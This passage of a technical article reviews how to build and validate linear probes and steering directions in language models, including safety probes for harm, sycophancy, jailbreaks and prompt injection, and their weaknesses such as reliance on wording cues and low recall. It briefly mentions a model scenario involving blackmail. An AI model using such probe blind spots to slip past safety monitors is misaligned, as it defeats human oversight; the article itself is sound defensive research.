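For depression, the opposite is flourishing and the neutral description is ordinary functioning. A stated lack means having no strong feelings, being undecided, or denying the symptom.

Directions learned from opposites transferred worst for all three concepts. For political stance, 13% coverage corresponds to a cosine of about 0.36 between the fitted direction and the one a new topic would need. This makes sense because the left-wing sentence on health insurance favours "publicly funded" insurance and the right-wing one favours "privately purchased" insurance, and those words do not separate left from right on most other policies.

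The high figures in the last column show only that a difference recurs across topics, and that difference could be one of wording. For example, the depression sentence "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" becomes "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal". If "not" appears in the same role on every topic, a direction that mostly detects "not" will transfer very well. The undecided political sentences may have a similar problem, since a phrase about not having settled on a preference can be reused for any policy.

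The opposites therefore have to cover many topics. A probe trained on fifty pairs about one subject is likely to learn that subject's vocabulary, and it would still score very well on a test set about the same subject.

### Keeping several directions instead of one

If each topic needs a slightly different direction, it seems natural to keep more than one. A conceptor does this by filtering a vector, leaving its components along some directions almost unchanged and shrinking the others towards zero. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks.

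To fit one, an analyst subtracts the average from a set of activations and finds the directions in which they vary. If the variance along direction $j$ is $r_j$, the filter multiplies the activation's coordinate along that direction by

$$g_j = \frac{r_j}{r_j + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant that the analyst chooses. Directions with a variance far above $\lambda$ pass through nearly intact, and those with a variance far below it almost disappear.

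The choice of training examples matters because it changes the variances. Suppose a set contains texts from two poles in shares $p$ and $q$, with covariances $R_+$ and $R_-$ around their own averages and a mean difference $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. The covariance of the combined set is

$$R_{\text{pool}} = pR_+ + qR_- + pq\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The first two terms are the spread within each pole, and the last is the separation between the poles. A filter fitted to one pole around its own average lacks the last term, so it won't necessarily keep the direction that separates the poles.

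For example, suppose the two poles average +1 and −1 along a polarity axis, and each has a variance of 0.2 and supplies half the examples. The gap between the poles adds 0.25 · 2² = 1 to the pooled variance. With $\lambda = 1$, the pooled filter keeps 1.2/2.2 = 55% of the polarity coordinate, while a filter fitted to one pole keeps 0.2/1.2 = 17%. But if the variance along a subject-matter axis is 3, both filters keep 75% of that coordinate, because a conceptor keeps more of a coordinate the more it varies, whether or not it is related to the label.

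In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) pooled positive and negative sentences to study sentiment in two Gemma models. The ten strongest directions of the pooled set captured at least 95% of the difference between the positive and negative means, compared with about 10% for the directions of either set alone. They measured both figures on the sentences they used for fitting.

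The team later tested this on groups of text left out of the fitting: one of three review sites, one of five tweet topics, or one of fourteen symptoms of depression. They kept 20 directions, whereas 20 random ones would cover at most about 1% of the difference. The table shows averages over five models, with the range for the pooled filter in brackets.

| Concept | Both poles | Positive pole only | Opposite pole only |
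|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 75% (43–96%) | 60% | 56% |
| Political stance | 52% (30–74%) | 52% | 52% |
| Depression | 69% (30–92%) | 57% | 58% |

Pooling still helps for sentiment and depression, though much less than on the fitting sentences. It hardly helps for political stance. The positive label in that test means support for the tweet's topic, whether that is abortion rights or Hillary Clinton, so a filter fitted on four topics may not contain the contrast needed for the fifth.

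The advantage of pooling also depends on which average the analyst subtracts. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured every text from the midpoint between the two poles, the single-pole filters did as well as the pooled one on average, and slightly better for sentiment. Texts from one pole all lie on the same side of that midpoint, so their distance from it reflects the separation between the poles. The analyst still needs opposites to find the midpoint.

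### More directions did not make a better detector

Telling two poles apart is a different task from covering the difference between them. To test it, the team trained linear classifiers on two kinds of feature and evaluated them on the held-out groups. One classifier used the 20 pooled directions. The other used a single direction, the mean difference adjusted for the spread within each pole. This is the whitened mean difference that Schwarz used on harmful requests, except that $\lambda$ is added to the variances before dividing.

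The single direction was better in 25 of 30 conditions, tied in two and worse in three. At the middle layer, it correctly classified 87 to 95% of sentiment examples and 95 to 99% of depression examples, but only 58 to 65% of political ones, where guessing gives 50%. The extra directions seem to add mostly variation that doesn't help classification, so a linear probe doesn't need a more elaborate representation here. The political result shows that training against opposites doesn't guarantee a usable detector on new topics.

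In another test, they put both poles in the positive class by averaging positive and opposite texts together, then took the mean difference from neutral text. In 119 of 120 fits, both poles fell on the same side of the midpoint along this direction. Someone building a probe can make this mistake without noticing. For example, if they collect "texts about extremism" as positives and the collection includes condemnations, the probe will detect strong opinions about extremism, whether for or against.

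Conceptors have a clearer advantage in steering, where the goal is to change a model's output. Adding the mean difference to activations moves every text towards the same pole. In the team's tests, this raised the score for the correct pole on positive texts and lowered it by the same amount on opposite ones. The two changes must be equal in size because the same vector is added to every text and the score is linear. A 20-direction conceptor fitted to both poles strengthened the correct pole for both kinds of text in all 30 conditions, but in only 7 when it was fitted against an absence class.

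This asymmetry is a drawback for someone who wants to strengthen whichever pole each text already expresses, but not for someone using the mean difference as a detector, which has to give the two poles different scores. The conceptor's symmetry would be a problem in a detector. In the example above, the filter keeps the same 55% of a +1 and a −1, so a builder can't tell from the strength of the filtered vector which pole a text expresses.

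### A million labels from minimal pairs

Matched pairs are the most direct way to stop a probe from using topic, but the studies of harm probes used only hundreds of pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, published by Anthropic, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets of matched pairs, each with up to a million labelled examples, and measured how a probe's error depends on the number of labels and model size.

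They had a good reason not to use existing data. They could score 14 of 26 public safety datasets with a classifier that only counts words and two-word phrases, and its AUROC on those 14 was between 0.70 and 1.00. On 7 of the 14, an activation probe reached 0.90 or more with only 32 labelled examples. A probe that learns this quickly from ordinary harmful and harmless text may be learning little more than the vocabulary.

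| Dataset | What the two members share | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Subject and sentence template | Whether the last item is true of the subject |
| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is false |
| Policy violation | A request, usually with a model's response | Which policy clause appears beside it |
| General harm | As many words of the request as possible | The words that make the request harmful |
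| Jailbreak | One of 261 wrappers meant to make a model comply | The request inside the wrapper |
| Prompt injection | One of 65 carrier texts, such as an email or a web page | The request inside the carrier text |

The truth statements come from a public database of facts. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner replaces the Army with the Marine Corps. In the sycophancy examples, a user asserts the same kind of claim in one of ten ways, such as a hedged guess or an appeal to authority. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim, and the assistant agrees with both in the same words. Wu and Wei kept only claims that a small Qwen model correctly classified as true or false, so that agreement with a false claim is less likely to be a factual mistake.

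The policy dataset is a useful example for anyone building a probe for a particular set of rules. In one pair, the same question about breaking into an ex-partner's account appears once with a clause on cybercrime and once with a clause on physical harm. The question is equally harmful both times, so a probe that detects only harmfulness can't tell the two examples apart.

For general harm, Wu and Wei took requests from 31 public collections and had Anthropic's Claude rewrite each one as a real person might type it, then write a harmless version. One harmful request asked for a printer that can turn out passable "twenty pound" notes, and its harmless version changed "twenty pound" to "stage money". The median pair differs by seven words, and 15% of pairs differ by three or fewer.

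### Tracking words that occur on only one side

Even in minimal pairs, individual words can predict the label. If writers repeatedly make requests harmless by adding "own", as in "my own account", a probe can learn to associate "own" with the harmless label. The members of a single pair look well matched to a human reader, and the pattern only appears when someone counts words over thousands of pairs.

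While Claude was writing the pairs, Wu and Wei used a program to count how often each word, apart from a short list of common function words, appeared only on the harmful side of a pair and how often only on the harmless side. Once the two counts differed by 30, the program listed the word as needed on the other side, and later pairs were supposed to restore the balance. The lists were updated every minute. One way to restore the balance is to use the word on both sides. For example, the questions in one pair are about how people get cash from an account "they do not own" and from one "they jointly own".

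This didn't fully work. "Never" still occurred only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than it did only on the harmless side, and "own" occurred only on the harmless side in 14,815 more pairs than the reverse. Wu and Wei then edited about half of the one-sided pairs for the six worst groups of words, which reduced the imbalance to 7,377 pairs for "never" and 5,988 for "own", or 1.4% and 1.1% of the dataset's roughly 523,000 pairs. Neither word is much use to a probe by itself, but a probe can add up many weak signals, so a builder who copies the method should still test the finished pairs with a word-count classifier.

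Another rule may have given probes a misleading cue. Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmful member contained an obvious word such as "hack", "scam", "steal" or "illegal", but they allowed those words in the harmless member. They also rejected harmless members with phrases such as "without getting caught". If harmless members do use words like "scam", a probe trained only on these pairs could learn to treat them as evidence that a request is harmless. Real harmful requests are often blunt, so a training set also needs harmful examples that use those words.

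The pairs leave out other contrasts that matter for a detector. All the truth templates are affirmative, so a probe can still rely on how closely two things are associated, the feature that made earlier truth probes reverse on negated statements. The general harm set pairs every harmful request with a harmless counterpart but includes no everyday messages on unrelated subjects. For the jailbreak and injection tasks, Wu and Wei split training and test data by pair, so the same wrappers can appear in both, and the results measure performance on new examples of a familiar kind.

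### How error falls with more labels and larger models

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten training-set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is an ordinary logistic regression on one layer's vector for the final token. CC++ uses every layer at every token. It gives each token a linear score, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest smoothed score.

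They define error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect ranking. With a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe was close to

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. This is the floor that a probe approaches as labels are added. For the truth task and the Qwen2.5 models, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22} = 0.86$. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest.

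With $D$ labels, the error is approximately

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + (0.5 - E(N))\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is 3,400 for the same task and models. The fraction is 1 with no labels, which gives an error of 0.5, and falls towards 0 as labels are added.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is $0.15 \cdot 7^{-0.22} = 0.098$, and $\sqrt{7}$ is 2.65. With 1,000 labels, the fraction is 3,400/(3,400 + 2,650) = 0.56, so the error is 0.098 + 0.402 · 0.56 = 0.32. With 100,000 labels, the fraction falls to 0.013 and the error to 0.10. A million labels would reduce the error only to 0.098.

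Solving the formula for $D$ gives the number of labels needed for a target error $E$:

$$D = \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{0.5 - E}{E - E(N)}$$

The 7-billion-parameter model needs about 8,600 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and about 22,000 to reach 0.12. The number grows without limit as the target error approaches the floor, and no number of labels can bring the error below the floor.

The formula is a rough guide. On the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements, its root-mean-square error was 0.03 and its largest error was 0.115. The constants differ a lot between model families. The next table applies each family's constants for the truth task to a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the floor.

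| Family | Floor | Error with 1,000 labels | Labels for half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 440 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 510 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1,200 |

By this calculation, a Qwen2.5 model would need about 25,000 labels to match a Qwen3.5 model of the same size with 1,000. A builder can't use one model family's constants to plan a probe for another.

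Fitting the formula to smaller models of the same family is safer. When Wu and Wei fitted it to at least three such models, their prediction for the next larger one was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. These predictions are accurate enough to tell a poor probe from a good one, but a difference of 0.02 is large when the probe's error is 0.06.

### A simple probe needs fewer labels

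The label formula above is for CC++. The last-token probe improves more gradually, so Wu and Wei add an exponent $g$ to the fraction in that formula, which becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(D\sqrt{N}/B\right)^g}$$

For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, $B$ is 304 and $g$ is 0.61. The smaller $B$ means this probe starts to improve much sooner. The table shows the calculated errors for the 32-billion-parameter model, using the floors Wu and Wei predicted from the smaller models. These floors are 0.065 for CC++ and 0.077 for the last-token probe.

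| Labels | CC++ | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Wu and Wei measured the crossing at about 9,100 labels, close to the 9,300 they had predicted. With a few thousand labels or fewer, which is as many matched pairs as most builders can write and check, the simple probe was the better choice for this model and task. The crossing can come at a different number of labels for other tasks. Across all six datasets, always switching to CC++ at 10,000 labels gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 68% of cases, compared with 82% for the fitted formulas.

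A few dozen examples are enough for some contrasts but not others. With 32 labels, CC++ reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on half of the scorable public datasets. With the same number, every Qwen2.5 model was near chance on the truth pairs. The tasks differ, so matching alone doesn't explain the gap, but a builder whose probe does very well after a few dozen examples should check whether a classifier based on word counts does too.

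There is some evidence that filtering helps when examples are extremely scarce. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues estimated a mean difference twice, each time from one sentence per pole, and measured how far the two estimates disagreed. At the middle layer, passing one estimate through a 20-direction conceptor reduced the disagreement by 35 to 49%, depending on the model and the concept. With their largest sentiment samples, the unfiltered estimates agreed better. Some of the gain may come from shortening the vector, which reduces squared error but doesn't affect how a probe ranks texts. This is weak support for using a conceptor when a detector has very few examples, and writing another hundred pairs is probably a better use of time.

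### Errors that more labels won't remove

On the harm tasks, too, error fell with model size in every family, but the rate varied widely, with the exponent $\alpha$ for CC++ ranging from 0.04 to 0.63 across all tasks and families. At 0.63, tripling the model's size halves the error. Wu and Wei found the exponent of 0.04 for policy violations in Gemma-4, where doubling the model's size removes less than 3% of the error, so using a larger model is not a practical way to reduce it.

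Noisy labels may be part of the reason. The policy labels combine human votes, lists of categories and language models' judgements, and the policy task fitted the size formula least well. The general harm labels are also somewhat noisy. When a model checked each text separately, it disagreed with at least one label in 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the supposedly harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs.

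If 5.26% of the texts labelled harmful were actually harmless, a perfect detector would rank the other 94.74% above every harmless text and do no better than chance on the mislabelled ones. Its AUROC would be 0.9474 + 0.0526 · 0.5 = 0.974, an error of 0.026. A measured error near that level would reflect the labels more than the probe. It is worth having people reread the examples the probe gets most badly wrong before collecting more.

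A probe with a small error can also miss many positive examples. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an error of 0.10 catches only about 30% of positive examples at a false-positive rate of 1%. At an error of 0.056, the best result for Qwen2.5 on the truth task, it catches about 47%. Even with a large model and a million labels, a probe may work better as a first filter than as the only safeguard.

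### A training mixture to start from

None of these studies compared different mixtures of negatives for a harm detector, so any mixture is partly guesswork. The shares below are a starting point for a detector that screens requests. Harmful and harmless examples each make up half of the total.

| Part of the training set | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs of a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject | 70% | Tested: probes trained on such pairs separated new ones well |
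| Harmful requests in other styles, including blunt ones | 15% | Inferred from the words that Wu and Wei banned |
| Everyday messages on unrelated subjects | 15% | Inferred from the two-coordinate example |

Matched pairs have the strongest support, since Schwarz's probes recovered almost completely when he trained them on matched labels. The pairs should come from as many subjects as possible, though that advice is partly an inference, because the evidence of poor transfer between topics comes from work on sentiment, politics and depression.

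Most of the harmless members can be legitimate requests on the same subject as the harmful ones, such as a request for a warning about phishing. Perhaps a quarter should condemn or report the harm. In another quarter of the pairs, the two members should differ by a negation, with "not" in the harmful member as often as in the harmless one. Experiments with truth probes support balancing negation, but none of these studies tested it on harmful requests.

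The two unpaired parts should stay small because they bring back the difference in topic that skewed the earlier harm probes. Adding harmless uses of the same blunt words, such as a question about reporting a scam, should make topic a less useful shortcut, though this is also an inference.

Logistic regression and a whitened mean difference are better ways to fit the mixture than a plain mean difference, which works poorly with several kinds of negatives, as in the two-coordinate example. About 1,000 labels is a reasonable first batch for a last-token probe. Training on 250, 500 and 1,000 of them shows whether the error is still falling as labels are added.

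The builder has to hold out whole pairs and whole subjects for testing. If the probe then flags too many everyday messages, the training mixture needs more of those messages. If it flags warnings and condemnations, the mixture needs more pairs in which one member is a warning or condemnation. A useful last check is to train a word-count classifier on the same examples. If it separates the pairs almost as well as the probe does, they need rewriting before anyone writes more.

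## Checking that the direction stands for the concept

A probe that beats a word-count classifier uses more than individual words, but the extra information could still be tone, sentence form or subject matter. The table lists checks that can narrow this down, starting with those that take the least work.

| Check | Bad sign | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe on shuffled labels | It still beats chance on new texts | Whether the real probe uses the concept or something that accompanies it |
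| Probe the input layer | Accuracy is already as high as in later layers | Whether later layers add the concept or another cue |
| Change the concept in a text, then only the wording | Rewording moves the score as much as changing the concept | Whether the model uses the direction |
| Add the direction to the model's activations, or remove it | Behaviour stays the same or changes the wrong way | Whether the direction is a good detector |

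### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe with enough weights can learn arbitrary labels, so its accuracy may partly reflect memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. No rule connects words to these labels, so a probe has to memorise them.

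Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it can memorise most of the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Which layer looks best can also depend on whether probes are judged by accuracy or selectivity. They are more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

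A concept detector scores whole texts, and most texts occur only once, so memorising them doesn't help on new ones. The usual control is to shuffle the labels of the training texts, refit the probe and test it on held-out texts, where it should be right about half the time. This control is most useful for catching high accuracy that comes from trying many probes and keeping the best. If a builder picks the best of 32 layers using 100 test texts, and all 32 probes are guessing independently, the best will still be right about 60% of the time. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, would reveal this.

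Shuffling the labels can't reveal that a probe has learned the wrong concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. *CG-Probes*, by Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), provides a counterexample. They built probes to grade the risk in cancer patients' questions on three scales. Shuffling the labels reduced all three probes to chance, so all three passed, but the probe for sensitive topics mostly measured the general subject of a question. The test missed this because subject matter predicted the real labels, and shuffling destroys that connection just as it destroys the intended one.

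Two papers give reasons to doubt the word-based control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that attaching random labels to words creates a task that is unlike natural language and that a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. Judged by this gap (its selectivity), the method would have been the worst in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

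*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that capacity is less of a concern for mean differences when the direction comes from a separate set of examples. It compares such directions with directions from shuffled labels and with random directions, and divides the difference from each control's average by that control's spread. The spread matters because a random direction can separate two classes by luck if the classes differ a lot. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and random directions average 0.50. If the random results have a standard deviation of 0.05, the probe is six standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the probe is only two above, and a few random directions in a hundred would do as well.

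### Accuracy at the input layer

A probe can also be accurate because the answer was already in the input. In the blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (2026), Leung trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to separate sentences with positive adjectives from sentences with negative ones, and tested them on adjectives absent from the training set. Accuracy was 100% at layer 0, the fixed word vectors that enter the model before any processing. The new adjectives didn't lower accuracy because "glorious", for example, lies close to "wonderful" in that space.

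Leung then made the label depend on both the adjective and whether it was negated, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Accuracy at layer 0 fell to exactly 50%, as it must for summed word vectors when all four combinations are equally common. It rose to 73% at layer 4, 97% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 8. The first probe was also perfect at layer 8, but only the second probe's accuracy depended on the model combining words.

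The experiment also shows that a single shuffle is a noisy baseline. Leung reports a selectivity of 0.73 at one layer for the adjective probe. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the probe trained on shuffled labels must have scored 27% or less, far below chance. Averaging over a few dozen shuffles would give a steadier figure.

The layer-0 check only works if the probe combines all the tokens, as Leung's did by averaging them. At layer 0, the final token's vector contains nothing about earlier words, so a last-token probe on texts that all end in a full stop would score at chance even if a single adjective determined the label. High accuracy at layer 0 means that the test set contains no cases where the words and the concept disagree. Success on that test set is therefore weak evidence that the probe can tell a concept from its opposite, though the detector may still be useful.

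### Why a probe uses more than the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe will often use other features even when the concept alone separates the classes perfectly. Their proof is for probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same solution when the classes are separable, as they usually are in a small training set.

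Suppose a model represents harmful intent with one coordinate and urgency of tone with another, and a builder has four training texts.

| Text | Label | Intent | Tone | Score using intent only | Score using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | harmful | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| C | harmless | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| D | harmless | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Intent separates the classes without error. Tone alone cannot separate them, because each class contains one urgent text and one calm one. But tone happens to match the label in A and C, the two texts nearest the boundary. Giving both coordinates a weight of 0.71 moves those texts further from the boundary and raises the margin from 1 to its maximum of 1.41. With these weights, a harmless but very urgent text with an intent of −1 and a tone of 2 scores 0.71, so the probe flags it.

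The mean difference for these four texts is (4, 0), which ignores tone. However, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that if 99 of 100 harmful texts had an urgent tone, the one exception would hardly change the average, whereas a trained classifier can adjust to it. In their image experiments, mean differences did well with few examples but stopped improving as the number grew.

### High accuracy with poor alignment

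Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a probe captures the intended concept. They trained some probes on photos without the concept, and these were nearly as accurate as ordinary probes and pointed in a similar direction. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between their probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together.

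They then measured alignment in several ways. For what they call hard accuracy, they replaced the background behind the object in each test photo with a random one. For the segmentation score, they split a probe's output into contributions from each part of the photo and computed the share of the positive contributions that came from the object.

| Probe | Accuracy, normal photos | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Positive contributions from the object |
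|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16% |
| Mean difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14% |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the two ordinary probes lost most of their ability when the background was no longer a useful cue. The probe that did worst on normal photos did best on altered ones. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop. The last column is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each photo the object filled. Maps of the contributions also showed that the probe for "building" often responded to an unexpected cue, the upper corners of a photo, perhaps as a sign of sky.

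A third measure is less informative. For a probe direction $v$ of length 1 and a change $\Delta z$ in the activations after a harmless edit, augmentation robustness is

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z|}{|\Delta z|}$$

Logistic regression scored 0.938 on this measure for random backgrounds, even though its accuracy on them was near chance. In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would score about 0.98 on average, so a value close to 1 means little by itself. The denominator should be the change in score when the concept changes.

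### Editing the concept, then the wording

Such a comparison is easy to make with text. Kumar and colleagues define a feature as caused by a concept if changing the concept, and editing the input to match, changes the feature. The tester makes two edits to each text $x$. One changes the concept and as little else as possible, and the other rewrites the text without changing the concept. The tester then compares how far each edit moves the score:

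$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average } |s(x_{\text{concept}}) - s(x)|}{\text{average } |s(x_{\text{wording}}) - s(x)|}$$

For example, a harm probe might give a score of 5 to "Help me track my ex-wife's phone without her knowing", 2 to "Help me find out whether my ex-wife is tracking my phone" and 4.5 to "How can I secretly follow where my ex-wife's phone goes?". Reversing who is tracking whom then changes the score by 3, and rewording changes it by 0.5, so the ratio is 6. A ratio near 1 would mean that the probe responds to rewording as much as to the reversal.

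Řeháček and colleagues ran this kind of test on their three risk scales. They worked with Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website, and two oncologists graded a test set from 0 to 2. Each probe was the difference between the mean embeddings of high-risk and low-risk queries. The table includes the probes' agreement with the oncologists on about 90 real queries, measured by a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

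| Scale | Effect of changing the grade, relative to rewording | Expected direction | Variation in score explained by topic | Probe's agreement with oncologists | Oncologists' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 3.7 times | 94–99% | 12% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Psychological urgency | 6.2 times | 94–99% | 22% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Topic sensitivity | 1.9 times | 78% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.82 |

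If the score changes caused by rewording are normally distributed around zero, about 13% of rewordings move the score at least as far as a typical change of grade does when the ratio is 1.9, and about 0.3% do when it is 3.7.

Řeháček and colleagues attribute the third probe's failure to its training pairs. For the two urgency scales, a language model rewrote real queries at a higher level of risk, so most high-risk queries had a low-risk partner on the same topic. The third scale, topic sensitivity, grades the subject itself, and the researchers had no such pairs for it. They compared 82% of its high-grade queries with the average of all the low-grade ones, which were mostly administrative, so the probe learned to separate clinical questions from administrative ones. They leave open whether a direction for sensitivity exists.

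A probe that responds correctly to edits may not grade texts well. The medical urgency probe's score moved the right way in at least 94% of cases, but its agreement with the oncologists was only 0.65, and that figure is slightly inflated because the team chose the embedding model and instructions using the same queries. An edit test compares a text with its own variant, so it has the same limitation as pair ranking.

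The result also applies only to the exact set-up tested. Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text. With Harrier-27B, agreement on psychological urgency was 0.62 without an instruction and 0.09 with a general one, so a builder who changes the instruction has to repeat the test.

The test edits need as much care as the training pairs, including a human check. If the same language model writes both, a probe could pass the test by detecting that model's writing style instead of the concept, so another model or a person should write the test edits.

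### Adding and removing the direction

Edits test what a probe responds to. Whether the model itself uses the direction is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the activations. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the two standard interventions are

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Steering tests whether pushing along the direction is enough to change the model's behaviour. Ablation sets the score along the direction to zero and tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. Neither is much use for an embedding model on its own, because its only behaviour is the vector it outputs.

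Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction changes its output, so a steering test needs a baseline. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions, applied at a strength that disturbed unrelated text just as much, raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

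Directions for unrelated concepts are a harder baseline to beat than random ones. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (ICML 2026), Fomin, David and LeVi steered Gemma 3 27B along emotion directions in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The effects looked less specific when compared with those of directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

Ablation can wrongly suggest that a model uses a concept, or that it doesn't. In the example with intent and tone, the probe weights both coordinates equally. Ablating its direction moves a text at (3, 1) to (1, −1), which reverses the tone. A behaviour that depended only on tone would then change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had been using intent. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of damage in practice when they repeatedly removed a concept's probe directions from a classifier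 that didn't use the concept. The classifier either began to use it or became less accurate. Ablation can also change nothing when a model does use the concept, because the model may carry it along other directions or rebuild it in later layers.

An unreviewed forum post from 2026 proposes ablation as a routine test for safety probes. Its author tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The procedure fits a mean-difference direction, then fits a second version after removing the direction in which texts of the same class vary most. If the cosine between the two versions is at least 0.80, it keeps the first, and otherwise the second. It then ablates the chosen direction and accepts it as causal if the behaviour clearly changes as expected.

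The procedure accepted a direction in 17 of 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other five. In Gemma 2, ablating the plain mean difference moved the refusal rate 3 points the wrong way, while ablating the cleaned version lowered it by 17 points. The author calls the record perfect, but used the same ablation test to decide which directions counted as causal and took the 0.80 cut-off from the same 22 cases. The procedure is sensible to try, but there is little evidence so far that it works elsewhere.

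### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

Steering with a direction can even have the opposite effect of what its scores suggest. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. They computed mean differences for five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the heads whose direction separated the classes well, then steered each head at more than 40 strengths.

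Some directions were inverted, meaning that they gave high scores to text expressing the concept but made the model express it less when added. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model chose wealth-seeking answers less often the more strongly the direction was added. Torop and colleagues picked three inverted directions and three ordinary ones for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. Because they selected the clearest cases, the study shows that inverted directions occur in all 15 combinations, but not how common they are.

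They don't offer a mechanism, but a simple arrangement would produce the effect. Suppose heads A and B both output 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the model's behaviour depends on 2B − A. A then detects the concept perfectly, and the behaviour is 1 with the concept and −1 without it. But adding 1 to A when the concept is present lowers the behaviour from 1 to 0, because A partly cancels B. Ablating A would raise it from 1 to 2, so ablation would also seem to give the wrong sign.

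Steering an inverted head tends to lower the concept scores in later heads, while steering an ordinary one raises them. Torop and colleagues used only the sign of this effect to classify the 90 selected directions, and got 81% right without generating any text. When they used the sign to decide which heads to reverse in an existing steering method, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

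Inversion does no harm when a probe is used only for detection. Head A in the example is a perfect detector, and reversing its sign because of the steering result would ruin it.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

Inverted directions are an extreme case of a more general difference. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions, using the same formula as the regularised whitened mean difference that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used for classification:

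$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ keeps the full effect of whitening, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the plain mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare steering fairly, they set every direction to a strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

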